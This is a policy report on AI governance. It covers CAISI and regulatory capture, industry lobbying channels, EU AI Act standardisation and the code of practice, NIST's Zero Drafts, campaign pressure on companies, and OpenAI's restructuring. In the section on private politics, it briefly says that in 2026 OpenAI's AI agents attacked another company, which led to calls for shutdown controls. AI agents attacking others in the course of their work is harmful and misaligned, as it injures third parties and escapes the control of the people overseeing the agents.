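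Supporters of the move think it could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information, which broke the story, that the centre had had problems coordinating with the Commerce Department and that its leaders therefore needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI. The events of June support this argument, since CAISI's staff were further from the White House then and their tests seem to have made little difference.

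The British institute also has close ties to the head of government, so an agency can have that access and still do good technical work. But the institute doesn't appear to have lost a director because of the director's previous employer.

If the move is meant to help CAISSI, the signs would be a permanent director, a larger budget and the return of public reports, including ones that embarrass companies the president favours. None of these had appeared by early November.

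### How to recognise regulatory capture

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that regulation generally "is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Dickinson applies this to technology companies. A rule may be worth millions to one company while costing each voter very little, so the company has a much stronger reason to lobby. Stigler argued that established companies often want strict rules, such as licences, because these keep out new competitors. Later researchers added the opposite case, in which companies get rules that are too weak.

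Regulatory capture is easier to allege than to prove. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter set a demanding test in 2013. A researcher must define what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry's deliberate actions plausibly caused the shift. Wei and colleagues adapt this into two conditions that must both hold: the result harms the public interest, and industry influence produced it. A good policy therefore isn't capture, even if companies lobbied for it.

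The public evidence about CAISI's year doesn't meet this test. Many people would agree that stopping the reports harmed the public, although the administration could answer that some findings would help attackers. The evidence that industry caused the harm is weak. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, and the White House reportedly removed Burns because of his connection to an AI company. A rival company might have encouraged these decisions in private, but nobody has shown that one did, so political control is a better description of what happened.

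### The channels of industry influence

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with experts from government, universities and civil society, none of whom then worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. They asked how the industry was trying to influence US policy. These were the most common answers:

- **Agenda-setting (15 interviews).** Companies influence which problems and solutions officials consider, for example by warning that regulation would lose a race with China.
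- **Advocacy (13).** Lobbyists meet officials at private meetings, dinners and events.
- **Academic capture (10).** Companies fund researchers or provide the computing power they need.
- **Information management (9).** Companies withhold important facts about their models and publicise flattering ones.
- **Status (7).** Officials defer to technical experts and famous executives.
- **Media capture (7).** Companies pay for sponsored articles and host events with news organisations.

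Only one interviewee mentioned companies overwhelming officials with information, which is consistent with the later evidence from public comments on AI. The numbers count the interviews in which experts named a channel as important, and don't measure how well it works. The researchers didn't choose the experts at random. Most of the experts didn't think companies had captured US AI policy.

Later events support some of what the interviewees said. Most were more worried about weak rules than about strict ones that protect big companies, and the White House accord of September 2026 relies on what Trump called "tremendous self-policing". ABC News reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. But company leaders were calling for federal legislation that same month, which is harder to explain as a wish for no regulation. One interviewee had suggested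 that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors have to pay for it too.

In 2024, no interviewee thought companies were trying to change the structure of the agencies that oversee them. There has since been a major dispute over agency structure, but the White House and Congress have led it.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) draws a stronger conclusion. It describes AI companies' control of regulation and public debate as a significant threat to the rule of law.

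### Safety work as an argument against regulation

Yew and Judge argue that companies can use safety research to avoid binding rules. In their view, a technique can protect people and also help a company influence the law. They don't say that the research is useless or insincere.

Their main example is testing models for dangerous abilities. Companies present these tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises, such as adding safeguards when a model reaches a certain ability level, but describe the science as too new to support detailed laws. In its response to California's SB 1047, Anthropic called the immaturity of this science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Governments then fund institutes to improve the tests, which makes the voluntary system look more trustworthy and gives legislators another reason to wait.

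Yew and Judge find a similar pattern in the release of open models, which people can download and modify. Google asked the EU to exempt open-source software from the AI Act, citing the software's value to innovation, and the final law does so with exceptions. Qualifying as "open source" then became valuable, and Meta used the term for models that critics didn't consider open.

This criticism applies to CAISI as well as to companies. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* treats the centre's 2024 testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic as a sign that industry expertise was leading government policy. An agency that depends on companies for access has a reason not to offend them. Advocates who campaign only for a bigger testing budget may therefore strengthen the voluntary system they hoped to replace.

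But a claim that the science is immature can be both convenient and true. Voluntary work can also lead to binding rules, as developers' safety frameworks did in California. Officials who have never tested models would find such rules harder to write.

### Protecting an agency without isolating it

Regulators need to learn from the companies they oversee, because those companies know the most about their own models. Wei and colleagues accept this and describe some industry participation as inevitable and desirable. Government also needs people who have built these systems. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, formerly led work on model alignment at OpenAI. A ban on hiring from AI companies would have kept out both him and Burns.

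A more practical protection is to employ enough experts to check what companies say. Several interviewees' concerns, from agenda-setting to withheld information, become less serious when officials can run their own tests. This requires steady public funding and legal access to models, since even a skilled tester can't examine a model the company won't share. Testing by officials also reduces the need for company-paid auditors, who have conflicts of interest.

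Limits on the jobs that officials can take after leaving government address the separate risk that officials will favour a future employer. If the limits are too strict, specialists may not join. One interviewee said that staff in government ethics offices often know too little about AI companies to judge conflicts of interest, so training them might help without making recruitment harder.

Most of the experts doubted that transparency would be enough to restrain industry influence. One thought disclosing officials' meetings with lobbyists would help only slightly. Giving civil society groups access before officials draft a policy could do more, because companies often influence the first version. However, wider consultation takes time. Advisory boards can also help, unless companies fill most of the seats.

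None of these measures would have stopped the White House from removing Burns or blocking CAISI's reports. A statutory duty to publish would have been more useful, because officials would have had to break the law or ask Congress to change it in order to block the reports. Congress could also require the president to explain a director's removal, or give the director a fixed term, although a fixed term could face a constitutional challenge over the president's power to dismiss officials. The letters from Budd and Khanna relied on persuasion alone, and the reports had not resumed months later.

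## Who shapes the technical standards and codes behind AI law?

Large companies are in the best position to influence Europe's AI standards, mainly because they can afford to send experts to several national committees at once. Consumer groups and trade unions can propose wording but can't vote on the result. Independent experts led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, although AI companies had meetings with them that other participants did not. In the United States, NIST is testing a more open way to start developing a standard.

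Finding out who takes part in this work is much easier than finding out who changed which sentence. The European committee keeps its drafts and minutes confidential, so most of the evidence comes from interviews, a campaign group's head count and official replies to complaints.

### From the Commission's request to official citation

Since 1985 the EU has often limited its product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to harmonised standards. The AI Act does the same for high-risk systems. For example, it requires developers to reduce a system's risks to an "acceptable" level but doesn't define "acceptable". Harmonised standards are voluntary, but most companies will probably follow them because that is the easiest way to show that they comply with the Act.

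The table shows who takes part at each stage. It draws on the European Commission's February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, and on *Ongoing and past projects* by ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation.

| Stage | Who can speak | Who writes or decides |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Four EU-funded groups, for small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers | The Commission writes the request, and CEN and CENELEC accept it |
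| Drafting | Experts from national standards bodies, partner and liaison organisations, and Commission officials | Experts in working groups write the text by consensus |
| Public enquiry | Anyone, through a national standards body | The committee's experts deal with the comments |
| Formal vote | The four EU-funded groups can give an opinion | National standards bodies vote |
| Citation | CEN and CENELEC submit the finished standard | The Commission decides whether to cite it in the EU's Official Journal |
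| Objection | The European Parliament and member states | The Commission keeps, restricts or withdraws the citation |

Drafting and voting involve different people. In JTC 21's working groups, experts speak for themselves and their employers. When the committee votes, each national body votes according to a position agreed at home in its "mirror committee". An advocate can therefore win over a working group and still lose the votes of countries where nobody made the same argument to the mirror committee.

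The Commission has no vote on the standards, but it still has power over the result. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft standard for the AI Act. They found problems with the level of technical detail and how the standards fitted together. If a finished standard doesn't meet the Act's requirements, the Commission can refuse to cite it and may write its own "common specifications" instead. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so. The Commission says it can't interfere with technical content that satisfies the law, so an advocate who asks it to step in needs to show a conflict with the Act.

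### Ways into the committee

ANEC describes several ways for a civil society group to take part, but only joining a national standards body leads to a share in a vote. The group joins the mirror committee on AI and can then ask the national body to nominate the group's expert to JTC 21 or a working group. This can also give the group access to the global committees at ISO and IEC, whose standards Europe often adopts.

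A group can also apply to become a liaison organisation, as the children's online rights group 5Rights Foundation has done. Liaison organisations can attend meetings, read working documents and submit technical proposals, but they can't vote. An organisation with less time can join ANEC's working group on digital issues, which briefs the experts who represent consumers on the committee.

Organisations can join some other standards bodies directly, such as ETSI and IEEE. This route is simpler, but the Commission asked only CEN and CENELEC to develop standards for the AI Act, so work done elsewhere can influence those standards only indirectly.

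### How a definition of risk became a question of rights

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, a set of procedures for designing, testing and monitoring their products. *Bias baked in*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that large technology companies pushed for Europe to use an existing global standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001.

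According to the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the problem was that ISO understands "risk" as risk to the organisation, while the Act addresses risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. An expert who worked on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that the ISO definition would have let companies balance human rights against profit.

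Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and finds that the software wrongly rejects more older people than younger ones. Under the ISO definition, the company could consider only its own possible losses from lawsuits and lost customers, and leave the software alone if fixing it would cost more. Under the Act's definition, it must consider the harm to the applicants, even if none of them finds out.

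After an argument that delayed the work by more than a year, JTC 21's experts agreed to go through the ISO standard line by line, keeping the text that suited the Act and writing new text where it didn't. The Commission also assessed ISO/IEC 42001 and ruled it unsuitable for this part of the Act.

The replacement, EN 18286, is the first harmonised standard for the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a clearer way for companies to show that their quality management complies with Article 17. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect on 14 October after the Commission cited it, according to the tracker Digital Policy Alert.

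Companies don't always win on the committee. Those that wanted to use ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged didn't get their way, even though a Microsoft employee had edited that standard and was also JTC 21's editor for the subject. The wording of the Act gave their opponents an argument that didn't depend on outnumbering the companies on the committee, and the Commission's power to refuse to cite a standard probably made that argument hard to ignore.

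The ISO standard may still have a role in Europe. In May 2025 JTC 21 agreed to hold a ballot on adopting it as an ordinary European standard, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). Companies could choose to follow such a standard, but they wouldn't be presumed to comply with Article 17 by doing so.

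### Procedures or results?

A standard can require a company to follow certain steps or to achieve a certain result. Sebastian Hallensleben, the chair of JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies tend to focus on process, which can make it harder to enforce an outcome. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties gave bias in data as an example. A company could complete every step a standard requires for finding and correcting bias and still have a system that discriminates.

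A numerical limit on bias would be easier to enforce, but somebody would have to decide how much discrimination to tolerate. Engineers on a standards committee have no obvious authority to make that decision. Galvagna (2023) warned in *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights.

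In *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, a doctoral thesis based partly on interviews with JTC 21 experts, Gornet (2025) argues that standards bodies keep standards general to avoid hard choices about values. Gornet warns that the main standard on trustworthy AI could largely repeat principles already in the law and in ethics charters, leaving companies to interpret them for themselves. Gornet recommends standards for particular uses of AI, where JTC 21 could set more precise requirements.

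Separate standards for hiring, education and policing would suit some advocates better than others. A disability group, for example, might know a lot about how hiring software treats disabled applicants and have little to add to a general definition of fairness. But separate standards would also mean more committees to attend.

### Who sits on JTC 21?

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of the committee's members, and their code of conduct forbids participants to reveal who else was in a meeting. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn and other public sources for people who said they were involved, or whom others described as involved. It found 143:

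- 54 worked for corporations (38%)
- 24 worked for consultancies (17%)
- 23 came from universities and think tanks (16%)
- 13 came from civil society (9%)

The remaining 29 belonged to none of these groups. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies and nearly a quarter for American ones. Most European companies had one representative, while Microsoft and IBM had four each.

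The count is incomplete, since the Commission said in January 2025 that the committee had more than 200 registered experts. The search may also have found a larger share of the consultants than of other members, because consultants have a commercial reason to advertise their committee work online, though Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias in who mentions it.

The Commission has given two different descriptions of the committee's membership. In January 2025 it accepted that industry was still the majority, and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The newer claim comes from a survey of members that a JTC 21 task group launched in March 2025. The results are on a platform that requires a login,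 and the Commission's reply doesn't give the response rate or the size of each category.

Consultants could explain much of the disagreement. Corporations alone made up 38% of Corporate Europe Observatory's sample, so the corporate majority it found depends on counting the consultancies as corporate. If some consultants described themselves as independent in the survey, the same committee could appear to have a majority from outside industry. Consultants don't have to publicly declare who pays them, so outsiders can't tell which description is more accurate.

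### How companies gain influence in several countries

A company with offices in several countries can join the standards body in each of them. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about people from seven countries who expressed very similar opinions in a meeting and turned out to have the same line manager. Camille Dornier, who had followed the committee for the consumer organisation BEUC, also described experts from different countries who worked for the same company and defended each other's comments.

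The national committees that publish their membership have few members from civil society. *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, a Euronews article by Kroet, gives the corporate share of members as 56% in France, 50% in the UK and 58% in the Netherlands. Only two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society. The UK still votes on European standards after Brexit because its standards body remains a member of CEN and CENELEC.

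Many members of these committees do very little. An official on one national committee estimated that about twenty people keep track of the work and that at most five write the standards. A small organisation could therefore have disproportionate influence by sending one person who did the reading. But companies could do the same, and they can pay several people to do the reading.

Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, and the company provided the venue for a JTC 21 meeting in Dublin in February 2024. When asked about a conflict of interest, the Commission replied that the host country's standards body chooses the venue, and that a university hosted the next meeting. A delegation leader must present the position agreed by the national committee, but one JTC 21 expert explained that an experienced leader can still influence a discussion through tone and timing.

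Companies can also get their wording accepted at ISO and IEC before Europeans start writing their own standards. By May 2025 JTC 21 had published 11 documents on AI, most of them adopted from ISO/IEC texts. Corporate Europe Observatory identified the editors of seven ISO/IEC standards related to JTC 21's work, and six of them represented companies. Civil society groups that sit on JTC 21 have no automatic right to join the global committees, and Dornier said following both would double the resources they need.

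### What it costs to take part

Gornet's interviews show that experts from large companies tend to work in teams, while academics and civil society experts on the same committee often struggle to find the time and money to take part. Many of these academics and civil society experts find the process frustrating.

Natalia Giorgi of ETUC told Corporate Europe Observatory that collecting feedback while taking an active part in meetings is "a full-time job". Experts usually pay for their own travel and hotels. Newcomers also have a lot to learn, and one expert from a non-profit waited nine months to get access to the documents. An organisation that can spare only one staff member for one day a week might do better to brief ANEC's or ETUC's experts than to send its own.

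EU grants pay for some of this work. In an average year the Commission gives €1.37 million to ANEC and €366,000 to ETUC for standards on every subject, from toys to machinery. The Commission's own evaluation found that EU funding mostly covers the costs of the four recognised groups, but that long procedures and a shortage of skills still limit what they can do.

ANEC added an AI task force of nine consumer experts from eight countries, with money from the European AI & Society Fund. They met in Brussels in April 2025, received training, and prepared to join their national mirror committees. This is a sensible response to the voting rules because ANEC itself has no vote, although nine people can't cover more than 30 national bodies.

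### What consumer groups and unions have changed

The clearest achievements of ANEC and ETUC concern who takes part. In January 2023, after a joint proposal from ETUC and Small Business Standards, JTC 21 created a task group on inclusiveness. ETUC has chaired it since it began, and an ANEC representative later became co-chair. The group has surveyed the committee's members, proposed measures to include more people, and helped publish a public newsletter. In April 2025 it also helped arrange a workshop where the editors of the draft risk management standard explained its structure to invited civil society groups.

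Small Business Standards has a more powerful position because it leads the working group responsible for the standards on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment (checking that a product meets the rules). Small companies share some interests with consumer groups, such as having requirements clear enough to follow without a team of lawyers, but they may also want ones that cost less to meet.

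Evidence about the wording of the standards is much weaker. Civil society experts told Corporate Europe Observatory their work was improving the protection of fundamental rights, but the investigation doesn't connect any clause to ANEC or ETUC. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 ended as many rights groups would have wanted, but the Commission and other experts also opposed the standard. Dornier said the effect of greater participation would become clear only after the votes.

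The public enquiry may provide better evidence. ANEC has worked on a checklist that civil society groups can use to check a draft against fundamental rights requirements. If a group publishes the comments it submits, researchers can compare them with the draft and the final standard. This would show which requests were met, but as with comments on US regulations, it wouldn't prove that the comments caused the changes.

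### Should the committee's work be public?

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that the Commission was failing to apply principles of openness to standards that have legal force. It wanted the committee to publish its minutes, working documents and experts' affiliations, and consultants to name their clients. It relied on a 2024 judgment in which the EU's highest court found an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law.

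The Commission replied that a standard has no legal effect until it is finished and the Commission cites it. It argued that the judgment therefore doesn't cover drafts or minutes. It also argued that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards through their national members. The Commission rejected applying its expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules to the committee, saying they would exclude companies that build AI systems and leave the committee without their technical knowledge.

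The Commission has a point about conflicts of interest, but that doesn't justify keeping the experts' employers secret. A committee could include a Microsoft engineer and disclose that the engineer works there. The argument about drafts also means that, outside the comment period before the vote, the public has no right to read a standard until it is too late to change it.

In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted that the court had not decided whether the public interest extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. Anjinho eventually found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the standards properly and is working to involve civil society. But on 27 November 2026, the Commission was asked to make the standards work more transparent,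 according to the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The complaint had produced a detailed official account of the process, but no promise yet to publish the minutes.

### Late standards and the Digital Omnibus

CEN and CENELEC were so late with the standards that the EU changed the law. The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. According to slides from the Council of the EU, a new request in 2025 moved the deadline to August 2026. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems were due to start that month, so companies would have had almost no time to apply the standards even if CEN and CENELEC had met the new deadline.

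In June 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act. Its opening paragraphs cite "the delayed preparation of standards" (EUR-Lex). The requirements for high-risk systems will now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*).

The delay gave companies more time to prepare, but people who apply for jobs or public benefits will wait longer for the Act's protections. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large technology companies of slowing the committee on purpose because they prefer global standards. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 took up more than a year, but a real disagreement about risk would also have taken time, and nobody has shown that the companies wanted the delay.

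Some businesses that dislike the Act are also dissatisfied with the Omnibus. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only bought time. If that view gains support, companies could use the extra months to campaign for weaker requirements, and standards experts could end up writing details for a law that is about to change again.

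Much of the technical work is unfinished. A fact sheet on Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, a government website, lists 18 published documents from JTC 21 and 35 under development. The draft in CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went to public enquiry in May 2026. A draft from the cybersecurity group did too, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists it for publication in January 2027. Advocates who missed the early drafting can still comment on other standards when those reach public enquiry, and their national standards body can tell them when that will be.

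### The code of practice

Work on the EU's code of practice took nine months, which was short compared with work on the standards, partly because the code's independent chairs didn't need agreement from more than 30 national bodies. The chairs included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the Commission received 430 submissions and that almost 1,000 organisations and individuals asked to take part. But the companies that provide the models also had dedicated workshops with the chairs, without the other participants. The group considered this arrangement even more favourable to industry than the standards committee, and expected the companies to do most of the work.

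Some special access was reasonable, because the companies had to explain which tests they could run on their own models. The stronger complaint is that others could not reply to what the companies said in the workshops. If a company told the chairs that a requirement was impossible, an independent evaluator who knew otherwise could not say so there. Publishing a summary of each workshop before the next round of comments would have reduced this problem without revealing technical secrets.

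The changes between drafts didn't all favour the same side:

- **Discrimination.** Earlier drafts included large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that companies had to assess. The third draft, in March 2025, made this optional, and discrimination isn't one of the four dangers that the final safety chapter singles out. Model providers gained, and equality groups lost. Other EU laws still ban discrimination, but they don't require a developer to look for it in a general-purpose model before release.
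- **Outside evaluation.** The final chapter's requirement for independent testing, which Partnership on AI had supported, favours safety groups and professional evaluators. Its exceptions favour the companies.
- **Misuse.** Gardhouse and colleagues find that the AI Act gives relatively little attention to malicious use, while the code demands extensive measures against misuse and cyberattacks. On this subject the drafters went well beyond the detail in the statute.

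These comparisons show who gained from the text, but not whose argument persuaded the chairs. Several of the chairs already agreed with safety groups that catastrophic risks were important, so the chairs might have included the same measures without the groups' comments.

Companies also had leverage that other participants lacked, because they could refuse to sign. A code that nobody signed would have embarrassed the Commission. Even so, the drafters kept measures demanding enough that Meta refused to sign, which is hard to reconcile with the prediction that the companies would write the code themselves. But the signatories keep a lot of discretion, since each writes its own safety framework.

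The code is also likely to influence later standards. A non-profit expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would "set the tone" for general-purpose AI because it would exist before any harmonised standard. Groups that lost an argument over the code may have to make it again when companies already follow the code.

### NIST's Zero Drafts

Private standards organisations usually begin with a proposal from their own members. NIST's Zero Drafts project lets other people help write the proposal. According to NIST, the project is meant to solve two problems: AI standards take too long to develop, and many people with useful knowledge never join a standards committee.

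NIST asks the public which subjects to choose, publishes an outline and then a draft, and revises the draft after comments. It submits the result to a private standards organisation, whose members can accept, change or reject it. Any standard that follows will be voluntary. The pilot covers two subjects: documentation of AI models and datasets, and testing of AI systems. NIST also considered terms for the parts of an AI system and methods for labelling synthetic content, and may return to them.

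In July 2026 NIST published its first full draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*. ANSI, which coordinates private standards work in the United States, reports in *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) that the templates would make it easier to compare models and datasets, and could help organisations that can't afford to design their own.

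The templates list information that developers should include and information they could include, so advocates can ask for specific changes. A patients' group, for instance, might ask for "groups for which the model performs worse" to be listed as information developers should include. Unlike most replies to an RFI, its comment could cite a line in the text and suggest a replacement.

Taking part was also much easier than joining JTC 21. Anyone could comment by email by 16 September, and organisations could offer to host a session where NIST staff would listen to their members. Submissions become part of the public record, so researchers can compare them with the next version. NIST may still use later comments when it contributes to the formal standard.

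The drafting process is open only until NIST hands over the Zero Draft. NIST expects the text to change again during formal standardisation, and the private committee handling that stage may not include anyone who commented on the draft. A company could skip the public consultation and ask the committee for its changes instead. An advocacy group that wins a change in the Zero Draft should therefore find out which organisation will receive the draft, and set aside some money to take part in that organisation's work on it.

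## What makes AI companies change their conduct?

AI companies have made their clearest concessions to officials who could take them to court. In 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California used their powers over charities to make OpenAI keep its nonprofit in control of safety decisions. Campaigners had also asked for this but had no power to force it. When researchers scored 16 companies on the voluntary promises they made to the White House in 2023, the average company could show that it had kept about half. The evidence about AI comes almost entirely from American companies.

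### Pressure without a law

The economist David Baron coined the term "private politics" for attempts to change a company's behaviour without going through government. Campaigners make a practice more expensive for the company or make the alternative more attractive.

Baron and Diermeier (2005), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, describe a campaign as an offer with three parts: a demand, a reward for meeting it (r), and a harm for refusing (h). If π stands for the company's profit, the company gives in only when

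π(after conceding) + r ≥ π(now) − h

Suppose campaigners ask an AI company to delay a model for six weeks of outside testing, which would cost it $200 million. If the campaigners' praise would bring in $10 million of new business, the company will agree only if it expects the campaign to cost it at least $190 million if it refuses. Publishing test results it already has might cost $12 million, so with the same praise, an expected loss of $2 million from the campaign would be enough.

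A company that sells little to the public is hard to hurt directly, so campaigners often go through its customers or suppliers. To get the timber company Boise Cascade to stop logging old forests, the Rainforest Action Network first persuaded the copy-shop chain Kinko's and the retailers Home Depot and Lowe's to stop buying the wood. Lowe's agreed before the campaign ran any advertisements. Boise Cascade then faced losing part of its market and gave in.

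The model also predicts that companies with a reputation for listening will face tougher demands, because campaigners expect to win. An AI company that talks a lot about safety may therefore attract more pressure than one that ignores its critics. A company that gives in has higher costs than its rivals, so it has a reason to want them to make the same changes. After Citigroup accepted the Rainforest Action Network's demands on lending, its chief executive offered to call the next two banks on the list.

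In 2026, after its AI agents attacked another company, OpenAI similarly asked Governor Newsom to strengthen California's SB 53 with shutdown controls and independent audits. These requirements would have imposed the same costs on its competitors, although OpenAI may also have wanted to influence a law it expected anyway.

Campaigns work differently when a government might step in. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2015) contrasts two boycotts. In 1995, Greenpeace opposed Shell's plan to sink an old oil storage platform. Sales at Shell's German petrol stations fell by as much as 40%, and the company gave in after two months. Years of boycotts over baby formula produced no credible voluntary change at Nestlé, but they led governments to intervene.

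In Egorov and Harstad's mathematical model, a company regulates itself only if it thinks the government will otherwise act, and the government acts only if it thinks the company won't. Each side therefore waits, and neither can predict when the other will act. A boycott makes self-regulation more likely when there is no regulator, and public regulation more likely when there is one. Nobody has tested the model on AI companies, but if it holds for them, a campaign against a company could lead to a new law in California, where legislators are willing to act, and to a company promise at the federal level, where the president opposes legislation.

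### Who can bind an AI company?

Courts can order an AI company to stop a practice or pay for damage, whether or not the company agrees. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic warned investors before its share sale that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its products. Outsiders can sometimes start a case themselves. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit, joined a law firm in bringing a class action against OpenAI under California's computer fraud law. However, a case can take so long that the model involved is no longer on the market when it ends.

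Charity regulators can also bind a company, but only if a charity owns or controls it, so they have a lot of power over OpenAI and none over most of its competitors.

Employees have no formal power over a company's decisions, but AI companies depend on a small number of specialists who could easily work elsewhere. When OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within days. Staff have had less success with safety concerns. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored employees' worries about the security of its models months before the 2026 attack.

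Customers can bind a company through a contract, for example by requiring an outside security test before they buy. A boycott by individual users is harder to organise and its effect on sales is difficult to prove, which is why the Rainforest Action Network attacks a company's reputation instead. Boycotts can also hurt a company politically. McDonnell and colleagues found that after a boycott, politicians returned more of a company's campaign contributions, Congress invited it to testify less often, and it won fewer government contracts. These effects could matter more than lost subscriptions to AI companies that want to sell to the government.

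An insurer can refuse to cover an AI company or charge it more, but a very rich company can do without the insurance. Insurers probably have more influence over the hospitals and banks that buy AI, which could ask their suppliers for evidence of safety.

Outside reviewers have the least formal power. They depend on the company for access and can do no more than publish their findings, often after the company has removed the sensitive parts.

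### Why shareholders may not be able to force a change

At many companies, campaigners can buy shares and ask other investors to support them in a vote. Anthropic, which went public in November 2026, has a structure that leaves little room for this. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects most of the board, and a single share that the seven co-founders hold through a company carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else.

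If every other shareholder voted for an outside safety audit and the founders opposed it, the proposal would lose by 50.1% to 49.9%. The founders can give away their ordinary shares and still win that vote. Their control ends only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

The same structure stops investors from forcing the company to put profit before safety, which is a reason to have it. For an advocate, it means the people worth persuading are the seven founders and the trustees.

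Investors can still sell their shares or sue if the company misleads them. *Through the mud or in the boardroom* (2015), a study of activism across industries, found that protests and boycotts were associated with more media attention, while lawsuits and shareholder votes were associated with investors seeing the company as riskier. Even a shareholder proposal that is certain to lose might therefore worry investors, although the study can't show that the votes caused them to see more risk.

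### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, benefits all of humanity. In 2019, to raise money, it added a business that the nonprofit controlled. Investors could earn profits up to a cap, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit.

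In December 2024 the company proposed to end this arrangement. A public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must balance a public purpose against its shareholders' interests, would run the business. The nonprofit would become a minority shareholder and do charitable work in fields such as health and education.

The attorneys general were already involved. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says that Kathy Jennings, the state's attorney general, opened a review on 9 October 2024, after news of the plan. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, in this case everyone. Jennings hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company*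 (2025) reports that by January 2025 Bonta had asked the company how it planned to move assets out of the charity.

Not For Private Gain, a coalition that included a former OpenAI employee and two advocacy groups, published an open letter to both officials in April 2025. Another coalition, EyesOnOpenAI, also campaigned. On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Not For Private Gain sent a second letter a week later, arguing that the new plan still fell short. OpenAI (2025) told Bonta in a letter that many of the legal arguments in a petition against it would "collapse under a fair account of the facts".

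The officials agreed in October 2025 not to object, in return for 20 conditions. The table is based on Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which compares the old structure, the first proposal and the result.

| | Before | Proposal, December 2024 | Result, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the business | Only a minority shareholder's rights | Appoints the company's directors and can block unsafe releases |
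| Mission or profit? | Mission came first | Directors would balance the two, at best | Only the mission counts in safety and security decisions |
| State oversight | Through the nonprofit | Almost none | Regular meetings and advance notice of major changes |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No special right | No special right |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Roughly 9–19%, with no profits above a cap | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares if the value rises tenfold |

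Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The company must publish a report on its mission every year, and its senior managers must be available to meet Attorney General Rob Bonta's office every quarter. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, and Bonta can hire experts to examine such a deal at the nonprofit's expense. The agreement sets no fines, but either side can take a dispute to the San Francisco Superior Court, and OpenAI can't end the agreement by itself.

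### What OpenAI didn't give up

The nonprofit lost its management of the business, its claim to the largest profits and its right to govern AGI. Directors may weigh the mission against shareholders' interests except on safety and security. Not For Private Gain criticises this exception for leaving out lobbying, where the company could oppose a safety law that might serve its mission.

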